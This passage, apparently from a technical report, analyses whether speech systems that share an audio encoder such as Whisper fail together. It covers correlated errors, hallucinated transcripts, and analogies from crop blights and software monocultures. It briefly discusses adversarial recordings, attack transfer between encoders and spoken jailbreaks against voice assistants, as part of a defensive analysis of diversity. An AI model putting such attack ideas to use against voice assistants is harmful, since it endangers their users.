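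The five companies had no known encoder in common, so similar gaps in training data can be enough to make separate systems fail the same group. An audio encoder now does much of what the older acoustic model did, and could pass such a gap on to every company that adopts it. But if two products built on Whisper failed the same group, that would not show that Whisper was the cause, since both might have failed that group without it.

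*Decoding disparities*, a later study of nurses' conversations with patients at home, found that Whisper and two Amazon recognizers each transcribed white patients better than Black patients. On Amazon's general recognizer, the median error rate was 33% for white patients and 50% for Black patients, according to the review *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*. Amazon has not disclosed its encoders, so the 2020 study is better evidence that the gap can arise without Whisper.

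### Which recognizers fail on the same recordings

A gap between groups does not show whether systems fail on the same recordings. In *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children*, Singh, Sahidullah and Kinnunen (2025) measured how closely the error rates of each pair of four recognizers correlated across recordings of children's speech. Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT were the most closely correlated pair, and Whisper had the lowest correlation with the others.

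Attacks also transfer between wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, so their similar designs and training seem to produce similar weaknesses in ordinary speech as well. None of the pairs shared an encoder, so the study did not directly measure what copied weights would add.

Singh and colleagues also calculated the error rate from always picking the best of the four transcripts. For first graders it was 27%, compared with 38% for Whisper, the best single model. For kindergarten children it was still 42%. Some recognizers therefore got right what others got wrong, but all four transcribed many recordings poorly.

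*Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) reports a similar mixture of shared and separate errors for eleven recognizers. Some missed many whispered words that others recognized, but all of them shared certain errors on Saudi and Emirati Arabic. Part of the difference on whispered speech arose before the audio reached a model, because applications detected speech differently and dropped different audio. Two products with the same encoder can therefore fail on different recordings because their software processes the audio differently before it reaches the encoder.

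### Text that nobody spoke

Whisper sometimes produces fluent sentences that nobody said, an error researchers call hallucination. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues sent 13,140 short recordings to OpenAI's hosted Whisper service in April and May 2023. The recordings came from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

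Whisper invented text for 187 recordings, or 1.4%. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper added a sentence about softened butter in a mixing bowl on the first run, and one about dipping sticks in egg wash on the second. Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something harmful, such as violence, a made-up illness or a false web address. The researchers looked for differences between the two runs, so they missed any invented text that was the same in both, and the true rate may be higher.

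Recordings of people with aphasia produced invented text 1.7% of the time, compared with 1.2% for other speakers. Pauses seem to contribute to invented text but leave much of it unexplained. On average, 41% of a recording from a person with aphasia was silence or background noise, compared with 15% for the others. Within each group, however, this share was only slightly higher in recordings that produced invented text than in the rest (42.4% against 40.6% for people with aphasia, and 16.2% against 15.4% for the others). A statistical model still linked pauses to invented text after accounting for the number of words and the speaker's background.

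The researchers then ran the same 187 recordings through six rival services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, and found no comparable invented text. Other recognizers could therefore handle these recordings without such errors, but they may still invent text on others, since the researchers had chosen these because Whisper failed on them. A shared component could spread this kind of failure, because whether it occurs depends on which model a company has adopted.

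### Whether the problem persists

When the researchers repeated the test in December 2023, Whisper invented text for only 12 of the 187 recordings. In the spring, 83% of the transcripts of these recordings had contained invented text, so chance variation between runs cannot explain the drop. Koenecke and colleagues attribute it to a Whisper update.

The problem remains severe when a recording contains no speech and the correct transcript is empty. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) examines which sounds trigger it and collects the phrases Whisper writes most often. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that, in the 2025 study, Whisper-large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of recordings without speech. Many of the outputs resembled subtitles or repeated acknowledgments.

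*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov et al., 2026) reports a rate of 87% for the same model on a different collection. The rate evidently depends heavily on the sounds and settings researchers choose. Both rates are far above the 1.4% for interviews, where most of each recording was speech.

### What an adopter could inherit

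Companies that adopt Whisper's encoder usually discard its decoder, and much of the evidence points to the decoder as a source of invented text. The decoder writes one token at a time and bases each on the ones before, so it can continue a plausible sentence after the sound has stopped supporting it. The invented text also varies between runs, as *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (2025) reports for runs with identical settings. An encoder with fixed weights produces essentially the same vectors each time it processes a recording, so these differences must arise mainly after the encoder.

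*Calm-Whisper* (2025) adjusted a few of the decoder's attention heads, small units that combine information from different positions. This cut invented text on recordings without speech by more than 80%, with little effect on the transcription of real speech. *Calm-Whisper* also cites an earlier finding that Distil-Whisper, which combines a frozen copy of Whisper's encoder with a much smaller decoder, invents less text than Whisper on long recordings. Changing the decoder can therefore reduce invented text even when the encoder stays the same.

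The encoder is involved too. Aparin and colleagues found that a simple classifier could predict from the encoder's internal values, especially those in the later layers, which recordings would lead to invented text. Altering those values lowered the rate of invented text from 87% to 27% for Whisper-large-v3 and from 73% to 14% for Whisper-small, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. The fault may still start in the decoder, if the encoder represents the absence of speech well enough and the decoder fails to use that information. In that case, a new language model could learn to use it, and an adopter would inherit little of the problem.

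An adopter could more plausibly inherit an encoder that represents noise too much like speech, or one that loses useful information when noise is present. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues examined seven frozen audio encoders in *Faithful Is Not Interpretable* and found a weakness of the second kind in a small version of Whisper. When they degraded the sound, the encoder's overall output changed little in direction, but the features a classifier relied on stopped responding. The classifier's score fell more than with any other encoder. A company that checked only whether the overall output was stable would have missed the problem.

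Models trained on Whisper's transcripts could learn to invent text, just as they could learn its other habitual mistakes. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) gives Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper as examples of such models. Distil-Whisper performs better than Whisper on long recordings, which shows that a model trained this way does not necessarily inherit the defect to the same degree.

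*Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) provides the closest test of inheritance in audio language models. Its title refers to whispered speech, not the Whisper model. The paper includes a set of recordings that contain only noise.

| System | Whisper-derived encoder | Noise recordings with invented text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, after further fine-tuning | Yes | 35.5% |
| FunASR | Unknown | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-ASR | No | 25.2% |
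| Seed-ASR | Unknown | 25.2% |

Qwen2-Audio had the highest rate, as expected if systems inherit errors from a shared encoder. But Qwen3-ASR also invented text for a quarter of the recordings. The two systems also differ in their language models and training, so the ten-percentage-point gap cannot be attributed to the encoder. A new system the researchers trained to recognize uncertain signals invented text for only 4.5% of the recordings. In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues believed the problem was specific to OpenAI, but it now appears in systems from several developers. Replacing Whisper's decoder with a language model may replace one source of invented text with another.

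### A measure of failing the same person

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, introduced a measure of whether systems fail the same people more often than chance would predict. They call it outcome homogenization. For k systems with failure rates f₁ to fₖ, it is

H = (share of people whom every system fails) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ).

The denominator is the share of people whom every system would fail if failures were independent. A value of 1 means that failure by every system is as common as independence predicts, and higher values mean that the systems tend to fail the same people.

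Suppose three voice assistants each fail 20 of 100 callers. If their failures were independent, all three would fail a given caller with probability 0.2³, or 0.008. H is the observed rate of shared failure divided by this expected rate. If all three fail the same four callers, H is 0.04/0.008 = 5. If they fail the same 20 callers, H is 25, though each assistant's failure rate is 20% in both cases.

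A high H does not identify the cause of the shared failures. In the earlier example, two separate systems receive a mix of clear and difficult recordings, and H is about 6.8 even though they share nothing. The maximum H also depends on accuracy. For three equally accurate systems, it is 25 if each fails 20% of callers, but 2,500 if each fails 2%. A group of accurate systems can therefore have a much higher H than a group of poor ones, even if its failures overlap less.

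### Sharing data and sharing a model

Bommasani and colleagues used records of German loans and answers to a United States census survey to test the effect of training models on shared data. They trained models to predict different things about the same people, such as whether they had a job and whether they had health insurance. They compared models that all learned from the same records with models that each learned from a separate sample of the same size.

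Models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate records did, although their error rates were almost identical. In some comparisons the effect disappeared or reversed, and it shrank as the datasets grew. In the census data, the models' failures overlapped more by individual than by racial group, so comparing group averages can miss people whom every system fails.

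Sharing a model had mixed effects. For images, the researchers trained models to predict whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. Some models were built on a frozen version of CLIP, a pretrained model from OpenAI, some were built by fine-tuning CLIP, and some were trained from scratch. The models trained from scratch were the most likely to fail the same people, followed by those with a frozen CLIP and then the fine-tuned ones. The researchers suggest that the models trained from scratch all learned the quirks of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP's much broader training data made the other models less likely to share failures.

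The text experiments used the pretrained language model RoBERTa and compared failures by gender, because the texts came from different people. Failures again overlapped more with frozen copies than with fine-tuned ones. A method that changed only 0.08% of RoBERTa's parameters produced about as little overlap as full fine-tuning, so the share of parameters left unchanged is a poor predictor of shared failures.

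These results support the distinction between frozen and fine-tuned encoders, but they do not settle the question for speech. The researchers never compared models that share one pretrained model with models built on different ones. That comparison would show whether companies' systems fail together more often when they all use Whisper than when they use a variety of encoders.

### Overlap in deployed speech systems

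*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to commercial services. For speech, it used tests of spoken commands and digits that other researchers had run on systems from IBM, Google and Microsoft between 2020 and 2022. The first three columns of figures below come from the paper's results, and the last two are calculated from them.

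| Dataset | Failure rates of the three systems | All three fail, if independent | All three fail, observed | H | Share of the best system's failures that the other two repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 4.9 | 59% |
| FLUENT | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% | about 260 | 53% |
| AMNIST | 1.5%, 1.5%, 4.3% | 0.001% | 0.2% | about 200 | 13% |

The last column is easier to compare across datasets than H, which is about 40 times as high on AMNIST as on DIGIT only because the systems were much more accurate on AMNIST. On DIGIT, when the best system failed for a user, there was a 59% chance that both of the others failed for that user too. If failures were independent, the chance would be 12%. Far fewer of the best system's failures were shared on AMNIST.

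Toups and colleagues also tracked the speech, text and image services over time. When one system improved, only about 10% of the improvement came on examples that both rivals got wrong, although these made up 27% of the examples it could have improved on. Progress by individual companies therefore did little for the people whom every system failed.

Difficulty explains part of the overlap. In a simple model with easy and hard examples, about a quarter of the examples would have to be roughly 3.5 times as hard as average to reproduce the results. The researchers could not test whether shared components explained the rest, because the companies disclosed little about their systems. Most of the data also predates Whisper's release, which further suggests that separate systems can share many failures without it.

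### Correlated errors among language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 published language models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with the 13% expected from random wrong answers. For 71 models on a second set of questions, the figures were 60% and 33%.

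In a regression on the larger group, with other factors held constant, having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points to this agreement and having the same base architecture added 7.6. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A study of speech systems would have to account for accuracy, since accurate systems built on Whisper might resemble one another simply because they are accurate.

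When a Meta model that handles images and the related text model were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. For a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, the figure was 99.87%. Unusually high agreement on wrong answers might therefore help researchers find undisclosed shared components in commercial voice products.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. Each error was the predicted probability minus the outcome. Under this definition, two forecasters who always gave probabilities near 50% would have almost perfectly correlated errors, because the outcome is the same for both. The result is consistent with shared flaws, but a high correlation could also come from questions that were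 hard to predict.

### Evidence for a specific encoder effect

The closest comparison in speech is Billa's test of audio language models against cascades that paired Whisper with the same language model. The table shows how often each model and its matching cascade gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Model | Encoder related to Whisper | News topics | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultravox | Yes | 96% | 68% |
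| Phi-4-Multimodal | None known | 94% | 44% |
| Random choice | | 33% | 17% |

Using a different encoder made almost no difference on news topics, which supports Billa's conclusion that the shared language model caused most of these errors. The larger gap on emotions might reflect the encoder, but Phi-4-Multimodal was also much less accurate on that task. On film reviews, where a single misheard word can reverse the meaning, 66% of the errors that Ultravox shared with its cascade involved a faulty transcript. Shared mishearing may matter more in some tasks than others. Billa matched the language models but did not vary the encoder independently, so the test cannot isolate the encoder's effect.

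A direct test could use a regression like that of Kim and colleagues. For every pair of systems, researchers would measure O, the share of recordings on which both fail, and estimate

O = b₀ + b₁(same encoder) + b₂(same language model) + b₃(same developer) + b₄(accuracy of the two systems).

Each term for a shared encoder, language model or developer equals 1 if the two systems share it and 0 otherwise. If b₁ were clearly above zero, systems with the same encoder would fail together more often than otherwise similar pairs. As in the comparison suggested earlier, all the systems would need to process the same recordings. The researchers would also need encoders trained separately on the same data, to distinguish the effect of copied weights from that of similar training. Running each system twice would show how often it repeats its own failures, which matters for highly variable errors such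 as invented text.

No study of speech appears to have made this comparison, and few existing products are suitable for it. The 24 identified systems in the earlier table form 276 pairs, but only five pairs appear to share an encoder that neither developer trained further. In four of the five, both systems come from the same company. The only pair from different companies is Qwen2-Audio and HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni, so researchers would probably have to build most of the systems themselves.

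## Historical cases: uniform crops and uniform software

Until somebody runs that comparison, the best evidence on the effects of sharing one component across a population comes from outside speech technology. Farmers and computer users have long dealt with monocultures, populations whose members are so alike that one threat can harm most of them.

### The 1970 corn blight

A corn plant has male flowers in a tassel at the top and female flowers on the ears below. To make hybrid seed, a company plants two inbred lines side by side and has to stop the mother plants from pollinating themselves. Workers once pulled off the tassels by hand. In the early 1960s, seed companies began using mother plants with Texas male-sterile cytoplasm instead. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and a gene in the Texas type keeps the plant from making viable pollen. Seeds inherit their cytoplasm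 from the mother, so every hybrid bred this way carried the same gene, whatever its other ancestry.

*The Corn Blight Problem*, Bauer's report for NASA, estimates that 85% to 90% of U.S. corn in 1970 had this cytoplasm. Southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, had been a minor problem until a new strain, race T, proved unusually damaging to plants with this cytoplasm. Race T spread through the southeastern states between late February and June. Wind then carried its spores north, and by late August it had reached Minnesota and Ontario.

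In July, forecasters expected an average yield of 83.1 bushels an acre, but the December estimate was 71.7, about 14% lower. Bauer notes that drought caused part of the shortfall, so the blight's share is uncertain. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, puts the loss at 15% of the crop, worth $1 billion at the time. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* gives about 16%, or $8 billion in today's money. AgWeb's *When the Corn Died* gives 25%, which is much higher and may include fields that were damaged but still harvested.

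The blight resembles a failure in a shared encoder because the plants shared one component but differed in others. The National Academies' *Genetic Vulnerability and Crop Diversity* explains that the gene that made the plants sterile also made them more susceptible to the new strain, which then multiplied on many varieties of corn. But the variety among the hybrids was limited. The same chapter reports that six inbred lines went into the hybrids on at least 71% of US corn land in 1969, so a weakness elsewhere in their genes might also have been widespread.

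A small experiment distinguished between the two explanations for a related disease, yellow leaf blight. Deane Arny and a colleague planted pairs of inbred lines that were genetically identical except for their cytoplasm. The lines with Texas cytoplasm were susceptible and the others were resistant, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (2025). Speech research still lacks an equivalent test, in which only the shared component changes.

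Accounts differ on whether anyone should have foreseen the epidemic. Bauer writes that nobody knew the cytoplasm was susceptible when companies adopted it. But Bruns traces the new strain to a discovery in the Philippines in 1961, and farmers in Illinois, Indiana and Iowa saw damage in scattered fields in 1969. *Reconsidering the Lessons* rejects the usual account that breeders made a catastrophic mistake and treats the epidemic as an unlucky result of a useful technology. Both views can be right, since the original decision may have been reasonable and the response to later warnings too slow.

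### Why the blight lasted only one year

The United States had record corn yields in 1971. Growers outside the deep South had planted 5% to 20% more resistant seed than expected, but Bauer gives more credit to the weather. A warm, dry spring let farmers plant early, and a cool, dry spell from mid-July to mid-August slowed the fungus. Even so, about 55% of the Corn Belt's acreage had slight or mild infection in late August, and nearly 20% had more severe infection.

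Comparing regions would also have been misleading. Bauer reports that the worst infections of 1971 occurred where farmers had planted very little seed with Texas cytoplasm. Those farmers had suffered most in 1970, so more of them had switched to resistant seed, but the fungus had survived the winter in the Corn Belt. A study that simply compared voice products with and without a suspect encoder could go wrong in the same way if the companies that faced the most attacks were the first to replace it.

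Genetic diversity does not guarantee safety either. American chestnut trees were genetically diverse, yet a fungus from abroad virtually destroyed them. The National Academies chapter calls such cases unusual, but they illustrate the hardest problem for diversity as a defense, which is a threat that every variety is susceptible to.

### A field test of mixed planting in Yunnan

Unlike the corn epidemic, the rice study reported in *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (2000) had a control group. Youyong Zhu and colleagues worked with farmers in China's Yunnan Province to plant mixtures of rice varieties in every rice field of five townships in 1998 and ten townships in 1999. They kept some plots with a single variety for comparison and measured the severity of rice blast, the crop's main disease.

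When susceptible varieties were planted among resistant ones, blast was 94% less severe and their yield was 89% higher than when they were planted alone. By the end of the experiment, farmers had stopped using fungicides. These are large effects at a realistic scale, but the 89% increase applies only to the susceptible varieties, not the whole harvest.

Disease control may not account for all of the extra yield. ECHOcommunity, a website on farming in developing countries, notes that the susceptible glutinous varieties were taller and may have received more light in a mixed field. In a later trial in Sichuan, drought kept blast low in 2001, but mixed fields still produced 0.5 to 1 ton more per hectare than hybrid rice alone, according to Rice Today. The tall plants in the mixed fields also stayed upright through a rainstorm that flattened those grown alone.

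Not every combination of varieties controlled blast, so the researchers had to choose mixtures by their effect on the disease. Planting mixtures also added little work here because farmers harvested by hand and could easily separate the two kinds of grain. For crops such as wheat, mixtures can cause problems for processors.

Mixed planting works partly because spores that land on resistant plants produce few new spores, which protects the susceptible plants nearby. A voice assistant that resists an altered recording doesn't protect the assistant next door, which is just as likely to fail on it. For speech, the rice result therefore supports variety less strongly than its numbers suggest.

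### The argument over Windows

Computer scientists borrowed the idea of diversity from biology. In *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) proposed randomly varying copies of a program without changing its specified behavior. The wider public argument about software diversity began in 2003 with a report about Microsoft.

In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) cited estimates that Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating software sold in the United States in 2002, and that its overall market share exceeded 97%. They distinguished two kinds of attack that could threaten a whole society. The first targets something unique and essential, such as an airport's flight control, which its owners can defend with enough money and staff. The second is a cascade, in which each captured computer attacks more computers. They argued that worms such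 as Nimda and Slammer spread fast because nearly every machine they reached had the same vulnerabilities.

The 2003 paper "CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" concluded that spare computers protect well against random faults but poorly against cascading failures, because computers running the same software share the same vulnerabilities. It recommended that governments reduce their dependence on a single operating system.

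The report came from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that many people considered an adversary of Microsoft, and one of the report's authors was fired over it, according to Datamation. These circumstances are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they do not make it wrong.

In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), a short exchange with Geer, Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft argued that variety in software costs too much. Airlines, he pointed out, standardize their aircraft to save on purchase and maintenance, even though one design defect could then ground a whole fleet. He also observed that living things share much of their basic chemistry and vary mainly in their defenses, as computers do when they run the same system behind different firewalls.

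*Monoculture or Mass Hysteria* (2003), by the industry analyst firm RedMonk, argued for patching and careful configuration. A company that runs two operating systems has two sets of flaws to watch for and may end up no safer.

Attackers can also write malware for more than one platform. The Morris worm of 1988, one of the first to spread widely, could infect two kinds of computer. Splitting a population of computers between two systems therefore makes more work for an attacker but doesn't necessarily protect half the machines.

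### A co-author's second thoughts

Bruce Schneier, who helped write the 2003 report, later found three flaws in its reasoning. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he still considers monocultures dangerous but argues that computers with the same software are less alike than they seem. The Storm worm infected between 1 million and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, at most about 1%, because machines differed in their antivirus software, firewalls, updates and settings. Products that share an encoder could also be less alike than they seem.

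Schneier also thinks the report underestimated the drawbacks of variety. One system that experts have locked down can be much safer than two that less skilled staff maintain. Finally, he argues that organizations can realistically achieve only a little variety. Traditional South American farmers grew hundreds of kinds of potato, while a company might manage two operating systems, which he considers little better than one. In a connected network, an attacker may need to break into only the weakest system.

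His objection to small amounts of variety depends on what the attacker wants. If breaking any one system gives access to the rest, adding another kind of system creates another way in. If the attacker has to break most of a group of separate products, a second encoder can help because the attacker may need a second attack. Voice assistants from rival companies are closer to the second case, but several voice agents inside one company could be closer to the first.

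### When uniform software is safer

The US Air Force decided to run almost identical software on its desktop computers. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider of Cornell University held a workshop on the plan in October 2007, with 18 speakers from universities and industry. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) presents the findings, which depend on the kind of attack.

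| Kind of attack | What it exploits | Effect of uniform software | Effect of varied software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Mistakes in how someone set up a machine | Helps, because experts can perfect one set-up | Harms, because there are more set-ups to get right |
| Technology | An error in a program's code or design | Harms, because every machine has the same error | Helps |
| Trust | The trust that machines in a group place in one another | Gives the attacker fewer kinds of machine to try | Harms, because one weak machine opens the way to the rest |

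The workshop advised the Air Force to go ahead because participants believed, without data to confirm it, that configuration attacks were the most common. They expected attackers to turn to technology attacks once configuration attacks stopped working, and recommended preparing for that with automated diversity, which Forrest and colleagues had proposed. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, also conclude that a monoculture combined with automated diversity is a sensible defense.

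One common form of automated diversity varies the memory locations that each copy of a program uses. Many attacks depend on knowing these locations, and an attacker who guesses wrong usually crashes the program instead of taking control of it. Users still lose the service when it crashes, and an attacker may guess correctly, but the company keeps the benefits of running one program.

This trick does not work for audio encoders. An attack on memory exploits details of how a program runs, so changing those details can defeat it without changing the program's normal results. A perturbation to a recording instead exploits the vectors that the encoder computes. Two encoders that compute identical vectors for every recording will do so for the altered one too, however differently they are stored in memory. Stopping the attack therefore requires changing what the encoder computes, which may also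 affect its accuracy on ordinary speech.

The workshop also warned that successful standards are a form of monoculture. The spectrogram is an example in speech, since Whisper and Alibaba's newer encoders use nearly the same one.

Uniformity can even help with defense. *Application Communities*, by Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis, proposes that independent copies of a program watch for attacks together, and that any copy that detects an attack warn the others. Such a warning would be less useful to unrelated programs. Companies that use the same encoder could share warnings in a similar way, if they were willing to tell competitors about attacks.

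### A failure with no attacker

On July 19, 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers (Crouse, *CrowdStrike*, 2024). Emergency services and airports reported downtime. Television stations went off the air and hospitals canceled appointments, according to The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*.

The computers all ran Falcon, a program that looks for signs of attack and has deep access to Windows. CrowdStrike had added a way to detect misuse of the channels through which Windows programs communicate. The new detection rules had 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20. The Hacker News (2024) identifies this mismatch as the most prominent of several errors. When an update used the missing input, Falcon tried to read memory beyond the end of its list of inputs, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's checking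 program missed the problem because of a separate bug. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the company had also relied on tests from March.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but repairs took much longer because many computers crashed again on restarting and technicians had to fix them by hand. CrowdStrike reported in its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by July 29, ten days after the failure. The number of sensors online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was nearly complete.

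Variety limited the damage in this case. Computers running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file and kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage*. An organization that used these systems alongside Windows could have continued part of its work. Microsoft estimated that the 8.5 million affected computers were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the harm was widespread because many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and other organizations the public depends on. An index of encoder concentration that counts every product equally would miss this kind of risk.

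The failure also depended on a central update that reached millions of customers almost at once. By contrast, a company that has downloaded Whisper's published weights keeps the same file until it decides to replace it, so OpenAI cannot break the company's product overnight. Hosted speech services do carry this risk, since the provider can change the model for every customer. Such a change can also improve the model, as apparently happened when OpenAI's service stopped inventing text for most of the recordings in the *Careless Whisper* study.

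### Failures that happen close together

Investigators could trace the CrowdStrike crashes to one file. Timing alone is much weaker evidence of a common cause. If several voice assistants failed in the same week, they might share a flawed encoder, but the timing might also be a coincidence, or the companies might all have rushed to install security patches that caused new faults.

Hurried patching would be a shared pressure rather than a shared component, so using more varied encoders would not relieve it. Investigators would therefore need to find the encoder or recording responsible before blaming a monoculture.

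### Spread and repair

The comparison with crops and computer worms is weakest on how harm spreads. A fungus or a worm reproduces itself, but someone has to deliver an altered recording to each victim. Variety among audio encoders therefore gives a different amount of protection than variety does against a fungus or a worm.

Suppose that an infected computer would infect R₀ others if all of them were vulnerable. If only a share v is vulnerable, the average number of new infections is

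R = v × R₀.

An outbreak grows when R is above 1 and dies out when R is below 1. With R₀ = 3 and 90% of computers vulnerable, R is 2.7, and one infection leads to about 20,000 new ones in the tenth round. Cutting the vulnerable share to 30% lowers R to 0.9, so the outbreak fades and does almost none of that harm.

Suppose that an attacker hides a command in a broadcast that reaches a million voice assistants. Up to 900,000 fail if 90% use the vulnerable encoder, and up to 300,000 if 30% do. Variety reduces the harm only in proportion to the drop in the vulnerable encoder's share, because the assistants do not infect one another. The calculation for worms would apply to speech only if assistants passed the attack on, for example by sending the altered recording to other assistants as a voice message.

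Speech systems are easier to repair than crops, at least in principle, because a company can install a new encoder at any time, while a farmer cannot replace the cytoplasm of corn that is already growing. But corn growers in 1971 already had resistant seed available. A company with a faulty encoder needs another one without the flaw, and then has to retrain the adapter and test the whole product again. Devices that run the model offline may keep the old encoder for years.

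People also keep using vulnerable components for good reasons. The National Academies chapter describes Sonalika, a wheat variety that Indian authorities stopped recommending because it was susceptible to leaf rust. Farmers kept planting it over vast areas because it ripened early and they liked the color of its grain. A developer might similarly keep a flawed encoder because it transcribes customers' speech better than the alternatives.

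### Relatives and chosen targets

Texas cytoplasm passed from mother plant to seed essentially unchanged, which makes it a good parallel for a frozen encoder. Most adopters of Whisper have trained their copies further, so their products are more like related crop varieties than clones. The transfer experiments described earlier had mixed results on how many weaknesses survive this training. Counting varieties can be misleading in both fields. After 1970, some breeders took the growing number of varieties on sale as a sign of greater diversity, but others pointed out that many had common ancestors.

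An attacker can also look for the most profitable encoder to target, whereas the Race T fungus spread wherever wind, weather and susceptible plants allowed. Suppose that developing an attack on any encoder costs $10,000, and that a successful attack on every assistant in the world would earn $1 million. If earnings are proportional to market share, any encoder with more than 1% of the market is worth attacking. With five equally popular encoders, attacking them all would cost $50,000 instead of $10,000, but each would still be a profitable target. Variety would deter this attacker only if each new attack cost much more or most encoders had tiny shares.

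Attackers can also choose to ignore the encoder. The Air Force workshop expected even a hostile government to avoid subtle attacks while obvious ones still worked. For someone who wants an unsafe answer from a voice assistant, the obvious attack is a spoken jailbreak like those described earlier, which does not depend on a flaw in the encoder.

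## Tests of diversity as a defense

Competing companies could each adopt a different encoder, so that an attack on one encoder reaches fewer products. A single company could also put two encoders in the same product and have it act only when their outputs agree, which might stop the attack altogether. Researchers have tested combinations within one system far more often than variety across a market, first with ordinary software and later with speech recognizers and image classifiers.

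### Across the market or inside one product

Encoder variety across a market raises the number of attacks needed to break most of the assistants in it, which is what systemic adversarial robustness measures. It does not make any one assistant safer. If five assistants use five encoders, an attacker who wants to break a particular assistant needs an attack on its encoder alone. A resistant assistant does not protect other assistants the way a resistant rice plant protects its neighbors.

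Encoder diversity can also deprive attackers of a freely available copy to practice on. If a company trains a private encoder, attackers can't use the gray-box method that Ziv and colleagues used.

A second encoder can raise or lower a product's risk, depending on how the product uses it. Suppose an altered recording misleads each of two encoders independently with probability 0.1. Some systems, such as SALMONN, pass the output of two encoders to one language model. If distorting either output is enough, the attack succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, nearly twice the risk with one encoder. If the product acts only when both encoders lead to the same command, the attacker has to mislead both, and the probability is 0.1² = 0.01.

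Those figures assume independent failures. If the failures have correlation ρ, both encoders fail with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p),

which is 0.055 for p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5. At least one fails with probability 0.2 − 0.055 = 0.145.

Requiring agreement also causes false alarms, because the product will block or query a harmless command when only one encoder mishears it. The last row of the table assumes that each encoder mishears 5% of harmless commands.

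| | Independent encoders | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds if either encoder fails | 0.19 | 0.145 |
| Attack succeeds only if both fail | 0.01 | 0.055 |
| Only one encoder mishears a harmless command | 0.095 | 0.0475 |

Correlated encoders halve the false alarms because they tend to make the same mistakes. A designer who wants to interrupt users less often therefore has a reason to choose similar encoders, even though these give the least protection.

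These calculations assume that an attack succeeds or fails by chance. An attacker who knows both encoders can search for a recording that misleads both, and each encoder's failure rate is then of little use for estimating the risk.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers tried this idea on ordinary software long before anyone tried it on speech. In N-version programming, which Eckhardt and Lee analyzed, separately written programs vote. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains why the benefit is uncertain. Spare hardware helps because parts wear out independently, but software fails because of design mistakes, and separate teams can make the same ones. An encoder's flaws are also design mistakes.

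In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million simulated cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested version.

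The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of those cases. The students' schools did not explain the shared failures, since every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

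Some programmers shared a misconception. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. At least two overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line.

Supporters of N-version programming, led by Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, objected that the students had worked casually and that 200 test cases were too few. They argued that a stricter method would have removed most of the faults, and that their own experiment had found hardly any identical faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They added that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults does not test whether programs fail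 independently. A NASA group that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs and also rejected the hypothesis of independent failures.

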